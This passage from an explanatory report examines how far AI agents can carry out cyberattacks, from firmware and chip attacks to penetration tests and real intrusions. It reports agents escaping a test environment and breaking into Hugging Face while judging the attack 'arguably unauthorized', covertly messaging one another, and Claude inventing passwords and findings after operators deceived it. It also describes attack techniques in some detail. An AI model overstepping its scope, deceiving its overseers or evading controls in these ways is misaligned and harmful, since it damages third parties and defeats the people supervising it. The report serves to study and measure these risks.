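| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 scored zero. In all ten runs it looked around two or three times, declared the mission complete and stopped, so the score doesn't show that it lacked the skill.

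The devices were software emulations running deliberately vulnerable firmware, and simple simulators replaced some of them in the larger networks. ElZemity and colleagues conclude that attackers no longer need expertise to exploit this class of device, but their evidence is only about crashing weak, emulated devices. They acknowledge that physical chips may behave differently.

In a harder test on a real device, the security company Forescout tried to make an industrial controller run an attacker's code. Forescout already had a working exploit for one WAGO controller and wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Claude had the old exploit, the second controller's firmware and network access to that controller, but no source code and no debugger to show what was happening inside the device.

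After some false starts, Claude crashed the controller. Getting the controller to run injected code took much longer. Claude pursued wrong explanations and analysed unrelated parts of the firmware until the researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6, showed it where the flaw takes effect, and helped it decode particular functions. Claude then discovered that the controller was erasing the injected code before it could run, and found a way to prevent this. This stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74. Once the controller no longer erased the code, Claude wrote two working versions of it in 12 minutes.

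The researchers then asked Claude to turn the exploit into a lasting means of remote control. One of Claude's tests destroyed the controller by writing to its permanent memory. Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and might not have destroyed the controller.

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, AI could crash a device. Forescout ran into difficulty when it tried to go further, which most attacks in the other study did not do. Crashing a controller can still do harm, since a supermarket whose refrigeration fails may lose its stock. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, so an agent would probably need less help today.

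Criminals may not need such exploits. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a recent hacking campaign targeted industrial controllers at American water utilities, energy companies and factories. Forescout says the attacks on water facilities succeeded because the controllers were exposed to the internet, and that attackers can often misuse the commands that engineers use.

### Firmware as a file

Firmware suits AI well because it is a file. An agent can take it apart and test its guesses without damaging anything. Many manufacturers offer firmware as a download. When they don't, somebody has to copy it from the device's memory first.

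In late 2025 a person might still direct most of this work. *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), an analysis of a home security camera, decrypted the firmware with an existing program, then used AI to help find which components handled the video and the web connection and to help make sense of the compiled code.

Bishop Fox's *Cracking Firmware with Claude* describes a more independent attempt. The security testing company gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an encrypted firmware image for a SonicWall virtual appliance, along with decrypted files from another version of the product, and told it to decrypt the image. A virtual appliance runs as software on an ordinary server, so there was no physical device to handle.

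Claude worked out that the key was inside a key-management program that came with the appliance. The program's master key had been split into pieces, and Claude found enough of them unprotected among the files to rebuild it. Claude then repeatedly tried to decode the program's storage by hand, until the researchers suggested running the program instead. Later it got stuck on a cryptographic setting, and a question from the researchers helped it continue.

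The article describes both interventions but elsewhere says that a single human question was enough. It also includes Claude's account of the work, which presents running the program as Claude's idea. An agent's description of its work is therefore a poor record of how much help it had.

Bishop Fox had already cracked the format by hand, so it knew a solution existed. It concluded that Claude had a senior researcher's knowledge but not the judgement to recognise when it was stuck. Deng and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents that attack networks.

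By August 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, could do more. In *Everything I own, owned*, Schlarp, a security engineer at Amazon according to TechRadar, describes using it on five devices within arm's reach. Schlarp gave Claude each device's firmware and the manufacturer's update program, and asked it to document everything, including hidden functions and the protection against altered firmware.

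| Device | Claude's working time | Prompts | What worked on the real device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 3.7 hours | 33 | Recording with the warning light off |
| Monitor | 1.2 hours | 13 | Changing display settings; Schlarp never installed altered firmware |
| Microphone | 4.2 hours | 32 | Controlling it through a hidden set of commands |
| Video capture device | 1.5 hours | 10 | A new program for updating the firmware |
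| Wi-Fi desk light | 2.4 hours | 10 | Installing altered firmware despite a signature check |

Some of the 98 prompts only told Claude to continue. Schlarp started the work on the video capture device before going to bed, and it was finished by morning.

Four of the five devices had little or no protection against altered firmware, so the results reflect weak products as well as a capable model. The light was a better test because it accepted only updates that its manufacturer had signed. Claude found a flaw that let anyone on the same Wi-Fi network turn off this check. One expert chose the devices and the goals, and people are more likely to write about successes than failures, so these cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. The closest measured figure is GPT-6 Astra's 88% on the compiled programs in SRE-Bench, though these aren't device firmware.

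These devices were connected to Schlarp's computer or network, so Claude could test its ideas on them. Schlarp points out that malicious software on an infected computer has the same access. An intruder who took over a Calder employee's computer might therefore be able to alter the webcam attached to it without anyone touching the camera.

If Calder stored its key in the firmware, an agent may be able to find it there, as Claude did with SonicWall's key, and the ninth task doesn't require a laboratory. If the key is in protected memory inside the chip, having the firmware isn't enough to get it.

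### Chips wired to instruments

Two kinds of attack can get around that protection by exploiting the chip's physical behaviour. Fault injection disturbs a chip, for example through its power supply, to cause an error that helps the attacker. Many devices check at start-up that their firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, a protection called secure boot. A precisely timed disturbance can make the chip skip this check. Fault injection works on many kinds of device. For example, *Glitch in the Sky* (Hsiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to drone flight controllers.

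A side channel is information that leaks from a device's power use, timing or emissions. For example, a chip uses slightly different amounts of power depending on the data it is processing. A single measurement is too noisy to reveal much, but statistical analysis of many measurements can reveal the cryptographic key.

Somebody has to open the device and connect the instruments. After that, much of the work is choosing settings, running the equipment and interpreting the results, which an agent can do through software.

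Fault injection is mainly a search for the right settings. In a hypothetical attack with 1,000 possible moments, 50 durations and 20 strengths, there are a million combinations, and trying them all at ten attempts a second would take about 28 hours. Ordinary programs can already run such a search. An agent could improve on them by recognising which failures look promising and concentrating on similar settings, or by noticing that a wire has come loose.

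The recorded course *Glitching Edge AI*, by van Woudenberg and Velegalati of the electronic test equipment maker Keysight, presents agents that adjust the attack's settings overnight. The target is a chip that runs image recognition in devices such as cameras and drones. Voltage faults make the device miss objects or detect things that aren't there. The course demonstrates the idea but doesn't measure how much faster an agent finds good settings than an ordinary search program.

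In *AI-FI*, a May 2026 demonstration listed in samsclass.info's security news, researchers used Claude Code to reproduce a fault-injection attack that bypasses secure boot on the ESP32, a cheap chip found in many connected devices. This is the clearest case of AI helping with a physical attack on a chip. But the attack was already known, which made it easier to reproduce, as it did for Bishop Fox. The difficulty also depends on the chip's version, because the manufacturer strengthened the ESP32 in 2020 after earlier attacks of this kind.

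*Security through Transparency* reports on a public challenge to break the RP2350, a chip with dedicated protections against fault injection. People found five ways to defeat its secure boot, using voltage, electromagnetic pulses and lasers. If an AI agent discovered an attack like these on a chip that nobody had yet broken, that would be much stronger evidence of its ability to attack hardware than reproducing a known attack.

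### Side channels that need no instruments

The best measured results on side channels come from software. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks that an ordinary iPhone app could observe without special permission. A language model read the system's documentation and proposed measurements that might reveal what the user was doing. A separate process then checked whether each measurement existed, whether an ordinary app could make it, and whether it distinguished between activities.

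The system found 39 new measurements of this kind. Using these and the ones already known, it was 98.1% accurate at identifying which of 100 apps was in use and 96.7% accurate at identifying which of 100 websites the user was visiting. With only the new ones, accuracy was 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites. These tests used iOS versions 15 and 16. In a smaller test on a recent version, accuracy was 82.0% for apps and 96.5% for websites.

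The language model found the leaks, while other machine-learning methods turned the measurements into predictions. The attack needs a malicious app on the phone, and it reveals the user's activity rather than a secret key. Xu and colleagues explicitly leave out power use and electromagnetic emissions, which would need different measurements and noise handling. Their accuracy figures therefore can't be used to estimate how well an agent would recover the key from Calder's controller.

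### What models know about attacking chips

An agent at a laboratory bench also has to understand what it is measuring. *CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this knowledge with 380 written questions and coding tasks about the security of cryptography on physical devices. Eighty concern side channels, 51 concern fault injection, and the rest cover subjects such as countermeasures and certification. Eleven models scored between 54.4% and 83.6% overall.

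| Type of task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 98.6% |
| Writing code | 95.1% |
| Diagnosing a described situation | 88.4% |
| Judging a claim and explaining why | 58.8% |

In the last type, a model must decide whether a claim is true and justify its answer. One example is the false claim that erasing a key from memory right after use is enough to stop someone who freezes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere. A wrong verdict scores zero, however good the explanation.

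The models gave the right verdict 88.5% of the time, but their justifications earned only 53.4% of the marks. The 88.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because guessing between the two possible verdicts would be right half the time.

Weak justifications matter more to a defender than to an attacker. If Calder's engineers ask a model whether a chip is safe and it gives the right answer for the wrong reason, they may rely on a protection that doesn't work. An attacker finds out from the next measurement whether an idea was right, though a wrong explanation can still waste days of measurements. Zhou and colleagues tested only written answers and code, so their scores don't measure how a model would do with real equipment.

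### Moving a probe over a circuit board

Before connecting instruments to a device, an attacker has to find the right points on its circuit board. GainSec's *AutoProber* automates part of this job. It combines a small computer-controlled milling machine, a microscope and an oscilloscope (which measures voltages), and an agent can control all three.

The agent finds the board on the machine's plate and photographs it piece by piece, recording the position of each picture. It joins the pictures into a map, labels the chips and pins, and proposes points to probe. After a person approves the points, the machine moves a needle to each one, takes a measurement and reports the result.

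This takes over some delicate manual work, but a person still has to do several things:

- build the machine and connect its parts
- attach the microscope and probe, and put the board on the plate
- approve or reject each proposed point
- clear the fault after any emergency stop

A person has to do the first two by hand, and also has to open the case before the board can go on the plate. AutoProber has no tools for soldering wires or removing a protective coating. The last two are safety rules rather than limits of the AI. The software would need little change to probe without approval, although a misplaced needle could damage the board.

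GainSec provides the design and a video but doesn't report how often the agent labels a pin correctly or how often the needle hits its target. Touching a pin may show that a connection is live, but the agent still has to work out what the connection does and whether it leads to the key.

### Opening the chip

The most demanding attacks expose the silicon inside a chip's package. Attackers can then aim a laser at a particular part of the circuit, as people did in the RP2350 challenge, or image its structure with specialised microscopes. Preparing a chip can destroy it, so an attacker who makes a mistake may have to start again with another one.

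No AI system is known to have opened a chip and attacked it this way. An agent could in principle control a laser through software, as it does a voltage source, and help interpret the images. But a person would have to prepare the chip and provide the laboratory.

The closest results to an attack on hardware concern design code, the text from which engineers produce a chip. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used three competitions in which organisers had planted 50 flaws in OpenTitan, an open-source chip design. Systems built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found 75–83% of the flaws.

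This result is weaker than it looks because the original design was public. One system received only a list of the differences between the original and altered code, and the others could look up the original or related material. The models could therefore find many of the flaws by comparing versions, without working out why the design was insecure.

To test this, the researchers rewrote parts of the code to look different but work the same way. Detection fell by 50% when they applied 10% of the possible rewriting, and by 78.6% when they applied all of it. So the original scores greatly overstate how well the models could analyse an unfamiliar design. But the rewriting also scattered useful clues and added misleading ones, which would make analysing the code itself harder too, so the fall doesn't prove that the models relied on comparison alone.

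Comparing versions is a shortcut in a competition, but attackers also use it. If Calder publishes a firmware update that fixes a flaw, an attacker can compare it with the previous version to find the flaw, then attack customers who haven't updated. Comparing versions is much less useful against the chip itself, because an attacker who buys a controller rarely gets the chip's design code, let alone two versions of it.

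### Does "AI cannot attack hardware" still hold?

AI can do parts of an attack on real hardware. Claude's exploit ran on a real industrial controller, and Schlarp took firmware that Claude had altered and installed it on a real webcam. People still do most of the physical handling. It is harder to say how well AI does the rest, because few of these studies measured success rates.

| Handling needed | Demonstrated on real products | Measured success rate |
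|---|---|---|
| Network connection only | An exploit for a WAGO controller, with much human help | 89% of 290 runs, on emulated devices |
| A copy of the firmware | SonicWall's encryption and five desktop devices | None |
| Wiring to instruments | A known attack on an ESP32 chip | None |
| Probing the board | AutoProber's mapping and probing | None |
| Opening the chip | None | None |

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible at least once, usually with an expert nearby, but not how many attempts failed or whether the method would work on the next device. Researchers could measure both for chips by wiring up a varied set, giving an agent a fixed time with each, and comparing its results with those of an ordinary search program. They could also test whether AI lets a beginner do the wiring and probing, since the experts in these demonstrations could have done much of the work themselves.

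The need for human hands also protects a device less than it protects a building. An attacker can buy one of Calder's controllers, work on it in private for months, and buy another if it breaks. If every controller contains the same key, someone has to extract it by hand only once, and it then works against every supermarket that uses the controllers. The attacker would have to get hold of each further controller and start again if each had its own key.

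## How do people and AI divide the work in real tests and real attacks?

In most experiments, researchers decide in advance which part of an attack the AI will attempt. In a paid test or a real attack, the people in charge decide how much to hand over, and they can step in at any time. They may keep a task for themselves because AI can't do it, or because they don't want AI to do it.

### Ten professionals and an agent on the same network

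For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks have about 8,000 machines and stayed in use throughout the test. Each professional received a student's account and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

The researchers also set several AI agents to test the same networks, including ARTEMIS, which they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, up to eight at once in this study, and another component checks the findings before submitting them. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the other agents. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

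Findings earned points for how serious the weakness was and for how hard it was to find and exploit.

| Tester | Valid findings | Invalid findings | Score | Place (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 0 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 2 | 95.2 | 2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 0 | 90.0 | 3 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 0 | 25.4 | 13 |

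The mixed version beat nine of the ten professionals, and its rank depends little on the scoring system. It came second for seriousness, and third for both difficulty and the number of valid findings. The winner had done a lot of research on the network before the official start, so the scores may overstate their lead.

The other agents did much worse than ARTEMIS. Two refused the task and one got stuck during reconnaissance. ARTEMIS ranked seventh when it ran on GPT-5, but another agent using the same model ranked last, so much of ARTEMIS's success came from the software around the model.

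ARTEMIS raised far more false alarms than the professionals. Two of the 71 findings that the professionals submitted were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

ARTEMIS worked through text commands and had trouble with anything that needed a graphical display. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote console. ARTEMIS found the same console but only reported minor faults in its settings. Text commands also helped it break into an old server that none of the professionals got into. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page, and the professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS connected without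 a browser.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of the agent hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed. The agent found each one at least once, so the researchers concluded that it had the technical skill but often didn't recognise where to use it. Chance also affected the results, because the agent had only one attempt at each level of hint. It missed the remote console with the most detailed hint, but found it when told only which machine to examine.

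### What the hourly rate leaves out

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The $18 an hour that the study's abstract compares with the professional's rate is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh.

Neither figure includes supervision. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. If Calder Controls had to pay a professional $60 an hour to watch the cheaper version, the total would be $78 an hour, more than the professional would cost alone. Supervision would cost less if one person could watch several agents or if the job needed less expertise. The monitors in this study were computer science students.

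The IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that the university's defences would normally have blocked. The study therefore measures how well agents and people find weaknesses, but not whether they would have been detected. Most real tests last one or two weeks, which would give both people and agents more time to follow up what they find. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study with much stronger ones.

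### Reports that somebody has to check

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test of a copy of the institute's own research platform, which runs on a commercial cloud service. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data. AISI tried three methods, each of which took people longer to set up than the one before:

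- a model read the platform's source code and reported weaknesses
- an autonomous agent explored the running system and tried to reach forbidden data
- a security researcher worked with a model, approved each action and followed the best leads by hand

Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious weaknesses, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Some described trade-offs that AISI had made deliberately. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time, even though it was the easiest to start.

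The other two methods both found a route that let an ordinary user reach other users' work. The route required five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens.

AISI concludes that the methods that people put more work into gave more conclusive and usable findings. The autonomous agent found the same route without a person steering it, but people had first built a test with a clear starting point and goal. An agent with such a goal can prove a weakness by reaching the forbidden data, whereas a model that only reads code has to judge whether the weakness matters.

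False reports have also become a burden outside such tests. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online. Security staff had to check each one, according to Help Net Security.

### Finding weaknesses without breaking the business

A tester can report real weaknesses and still do harm by stopping a service or opening private records. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small Stanford pilot by Ho, scored findings and harm separately. Four models each spent 30 minutes testing a simulated business website and another 30 testing a simulated water-treatment plant. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the service still worked and, at the plant, whether chemical levels were safe.

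| Model | Website: weaknesses found (of 11) | Website: checks passed | Website: personal records exposed | Plant: weaknesses found (of 10) | Plant: checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 7 | 66% | 4,659 | 8 | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 | 100% | 21,619 | 2 | 100% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The record counts include repeats, so they don't show how many different people's details an agent saw. An ordinary score would rank Claude Haiku first at the plant, even though the plant failed 83% of its checks while the agent was working. Similar failures during a test of Calder's controllers in a working supermarket could spoil the stock.

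The two models with no recorded harm found almost nothing, so their lack of harm is weak evidence that they are careful. The pilot used only small models and ran each one once in each setting, so it also can't show how carefully the best current models work. It does show that counting weaknesses can miss serious harm.

### Duties that stay with people

People still have to agree the scope, because only somebody with authority over a system can permit an attack on it. An agent can check whether an address is on Calder's list, but it can't make the list valid. If a cloud provider owns one of the machines, Calder's permission may not be enough, and somebody has to ask the provider.

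Judging harm depends on knowledge that may not be written down. A server that looks unimportant may handle all of Calder's deliveries on Thursdays. AISI's engineers knew which apparent weaknesses were deliberate, but the models didn't have that information. The problem is partly missing information rather than a lack of ability, so companies could hand over more of these decisions if they recorded such facts and gave them to the agent. A person would still have to decide how much disruption the company is willing to risk.

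The third duty is taking responsibility for the result. If a test damages a customer's freezers, the customer needs someone to explain the decision and pay for the loss, and an AI agent can't do either. Better models may make such damage rarer, but they don't change who is liable for it.

Attackers have reasons to make some decisions themselves instead of leaving them to AI, even though they need nobody's permission and don't answer to their victims. A Chinese espionage campaign is one example.

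### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had persuaded Claude to take part by claiming that they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests.

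| Stage | Done by AI | Decided by people | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack | Why they chose them |
| Reconnaissance | Mapping systems at several targets at once | The instruction to begin | – |
| Getting in | Finding weaknesses, writing and testing exploits | Whether to go ahead with the attack | How often they said no |
| Moving through the network | Collecting passwords and keys, finding out where they worked | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems | How often they said no |
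| Taking data | Copying it and sorting it by value | What to take and keep | The full amount taken |
| Afterwards | Writing records of the attack | Probably passing access to other teams | What those teams did |

Anthropic estimates, from the number, speed and pattern of requests, that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The figure therefore measures the volume of work rather than its importance. For example, choosing the target took the operators very little time but determined who was attacked.

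The approvals were quick. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and build an exploit, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. That is too little time to redo the technical work, so the reviewers were probably judging risk and plausibility.

They had good reason to check plausibility, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

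### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Eight months after that disclosure, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to attack it. Staff discovered the intrusion in July 2026, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company didn't yet know whose agents they were.

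*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents were OpenAI's, and that the company was running them with reduced safeguards to test how well they could build exploits. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Agents that were stuck on their tasks got out onto the internet and looked for the answers, reasoning that Hugging Face might have them.

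| Stage | Done by AI | Decided by people | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Picking Hugging Face as a likely source of answers | The test tasks, but not the target | – |
| Leaving the test environment | Exploiting a zero-day in a service that supplied software | To resume testing on 7 July, after an earlier breach | – |
| Getting in | Finding exposed passwords and keys online, exploiting new flaws | Nothing | – |
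| Moving through the network | Going from one machine to control over several groups of machines | Nothing | What some of the encrypted commands did |
| Taking data | Copying private datasets and four code repositories | Nothing | Anything missing from the recovered records |
| Ending the attack | – | Hugging Face removed the agents; OpenAI later stopped the tests | – |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, according to a technical report by OpenAI. They gained administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that run a service together) less than 13 hours after getting into the first machine. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour.

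The agents also divided the work among themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They left messages for one another in the service that supplied software. Some looked for exploits, others searched for passwords, and others coordinated.

This intrusion is stronger evidence than the espionage campaign of what AI can do unaided, because no operator approved the steps. It also took place on a company's live network, with real staff and monitoring. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but much of the spread happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that they reach somebody within minutes on any day. However, the agents had far more computing power than most attackers could afford, and they could pool discoveries from many separate runs.

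People didn't direct the attack, but they missed chances to prevent it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to one of these tests and decided they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. Most of the evidence about the weeks before and after therefore comes from OpenAI.

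The incident also shows why testers can't let an agent decide what is in scope. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal. The intrusion didn't improve the agents' test results. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring system would require more.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

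The most detailed record of a recent criminal intrusion comes from a folder the attacker left open to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that Malbear Labs, a security research group, found more than 70 transcripts in the folder. They show an AI agent spending more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre.

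The operator chose the part of the network to attack, declared three machines off-limits and asked about the agent's list of weaknesses. Many of the operator's other messages were as short as "Go on" or "Stop". The agent got in through a software flaw that the vendor had fixed in August. When security software blocked one of its attempts, the agent changed its approach without being told. When it lost a tool to the security software, it wrote another.

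How much the attack achieved is less certain. The agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but Malbear doesn't say whether it confirmed this with the victims or whether all 13 organisations were breached. Claude invented passwords in the espionage campaign, which is a good reason not to accept an agent's own account of its success.

The system that Google's analysts found writing and launching its own exploits needed even less attention from its operator. It looked for weaknesses by comparing software before and after each security update. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the server also held scripts for exploring a network and keeping access, but their presence doesn't show that the AI carried out those later stages by itself. A comment in the operator's files called the system a pilot, so the operator may still have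 been trying it out.

Other attackers divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations by spies, criminals and political activists between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what it stole. Some of the criminals didn't understand their victims' systems and left the details to the AI, so they can't have supplied much of the technical skill. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical.

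A wider count suggests that most attackers still use AI as an assistant. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used or probably used AI. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. But the share of attacks in which AI did at least part of the attack work itself rose from 0% in 2024 (0 of 27) to 16% in 2025 (13 of 80) and 45% in 2026 (79 of 177).

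These are counts of published reports, and journalists and security companies are more likely to write about an autonomous attack than about a criminal who asked a chatbot for help. The true share of autonomous attacks is therefore probably lower. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the first five attacks with AI agents confirmed in Switzerland succeeded, but victims may never notice many failed attacks.

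### What novices can do with an agent

RAND, an American research institute, tested whether AI lets people without technical skills attack systems they couldn't attack before. Its first test used chatbots from August 2025 and gave participants up to eight hours to solve a set of security puzzles. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles, even among those with some security background.

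In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, a programming agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions, and otherwise only dealt with programs that had stopped responding.

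The comparison is striking because the puzzles stayed the same. Part of the improvement came from better models and part from letting the AI run commands itself instead of telling a person what to type, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

No novices took part in the second experiment, but Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same result. This is reasonable for puzzles where the agent needs almost no help. However, the puzzles had no defenders, and the operator of a real attack also has to choose a target, avoid arrest and notice when the agent is wrong.

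Some evidence suggests that novices are already using agents in real attacks. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI warning about ARTEX, a free testing agent that criminals have used since at least August 2026. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once.

An operator who doesn't understand what the agent is doing may also miss its mistakes. CybersecAsia describes an attack in which the agent started a web server in the attacker's working folder and accidentally published the attacker's keys, target lists and records. An expert watching the agent might have stopped it. Researchers get their most detailed evidence from careless operators, and more careful ones may supervise their agents more closely.

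### Inability, caution or habit?

People may stay involved because the AI would fail without them, because they fear what it might do, or because they have always worked that way. If the person approved every action and did nothing else, the results should differ depending on which reason is true.

| Why the person is there | What would happen if they approved everything |
|---|---|
| Inability | The attack would succeed less often |
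| Caution | It would succeed as often, but cause more damage, break more rules or attract more attention |
| Habit | Nothing would change |

The authorised tests provide evidence that AI couldn't do all of the work alone. ARTEMIS missed a serious weakness that most professionals found, and AISI's engineers had to sort real problems from false ones. But ARTEMIS used models from 2025. In 2026, agents got through Hugging Face's network and AISI's Zero Energy range without human help, so if a person has to approve each step of similar work with the newest models, the reason can't be that the AI is unable to do it alone.

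Caution explains the division of work in the espionage campaign better than Claude's limits do. The human operators kept the decisions to launch an attack, use stolen passwords and take data. A mistake at any of these steps could expose the operation, though they aren't necessarily the hardest steps. Claude's limits also played a part, because someone had to catch the results it invented.

Some attackers have decided to do without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent set up to take up to 100,000 actions on its own. The security company Symantec captured the agent's instructions with a decoy system that didn't run the agent's tools, so the case shows what the attackers wanted the agent to do, not whether it could.

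It is hardest to show that people supervise AI only out of habit, because a supervisor who never steps in may be unnecessary or may be waiting for a rare disaster. Lin and colleagues' monitors saw no agent leave the permitted scope or do anything unsafe, but only five agents in the main comparison got far enough to submit any findings. If each run had a one-in-four chance of causing a problem, all five would still go well about 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

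Researchers could separate the three reasons by running many attacks on copies of the same network, with the same agent and budget. The agent would work alone in some runs. In others, a person could only approve or refuse its actions, and in the rest, the person could also give technical advice. If advice raises the success rate, the agent lacks some ability. If the power to refuse prevents outages or attacks outside the scope, caution is justified. If neither makes a difference over enough runs, the person is probably there out of habit. ARTEMIS's developers measured findings and Ho measured harm, but neither study varied what the supervisor could do.

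For real attacks, the transcripts Malbear found could provide some of the same evidence. Researchers could count how often the operator's messages changed what the agent did next, and check whether those changes got it past an obstacle or only kept it away from something. An operator who mostly typed "Go on" was probably adding very little skill, though the agent had to leave three machines alone, which suggests the operator was worried about something.
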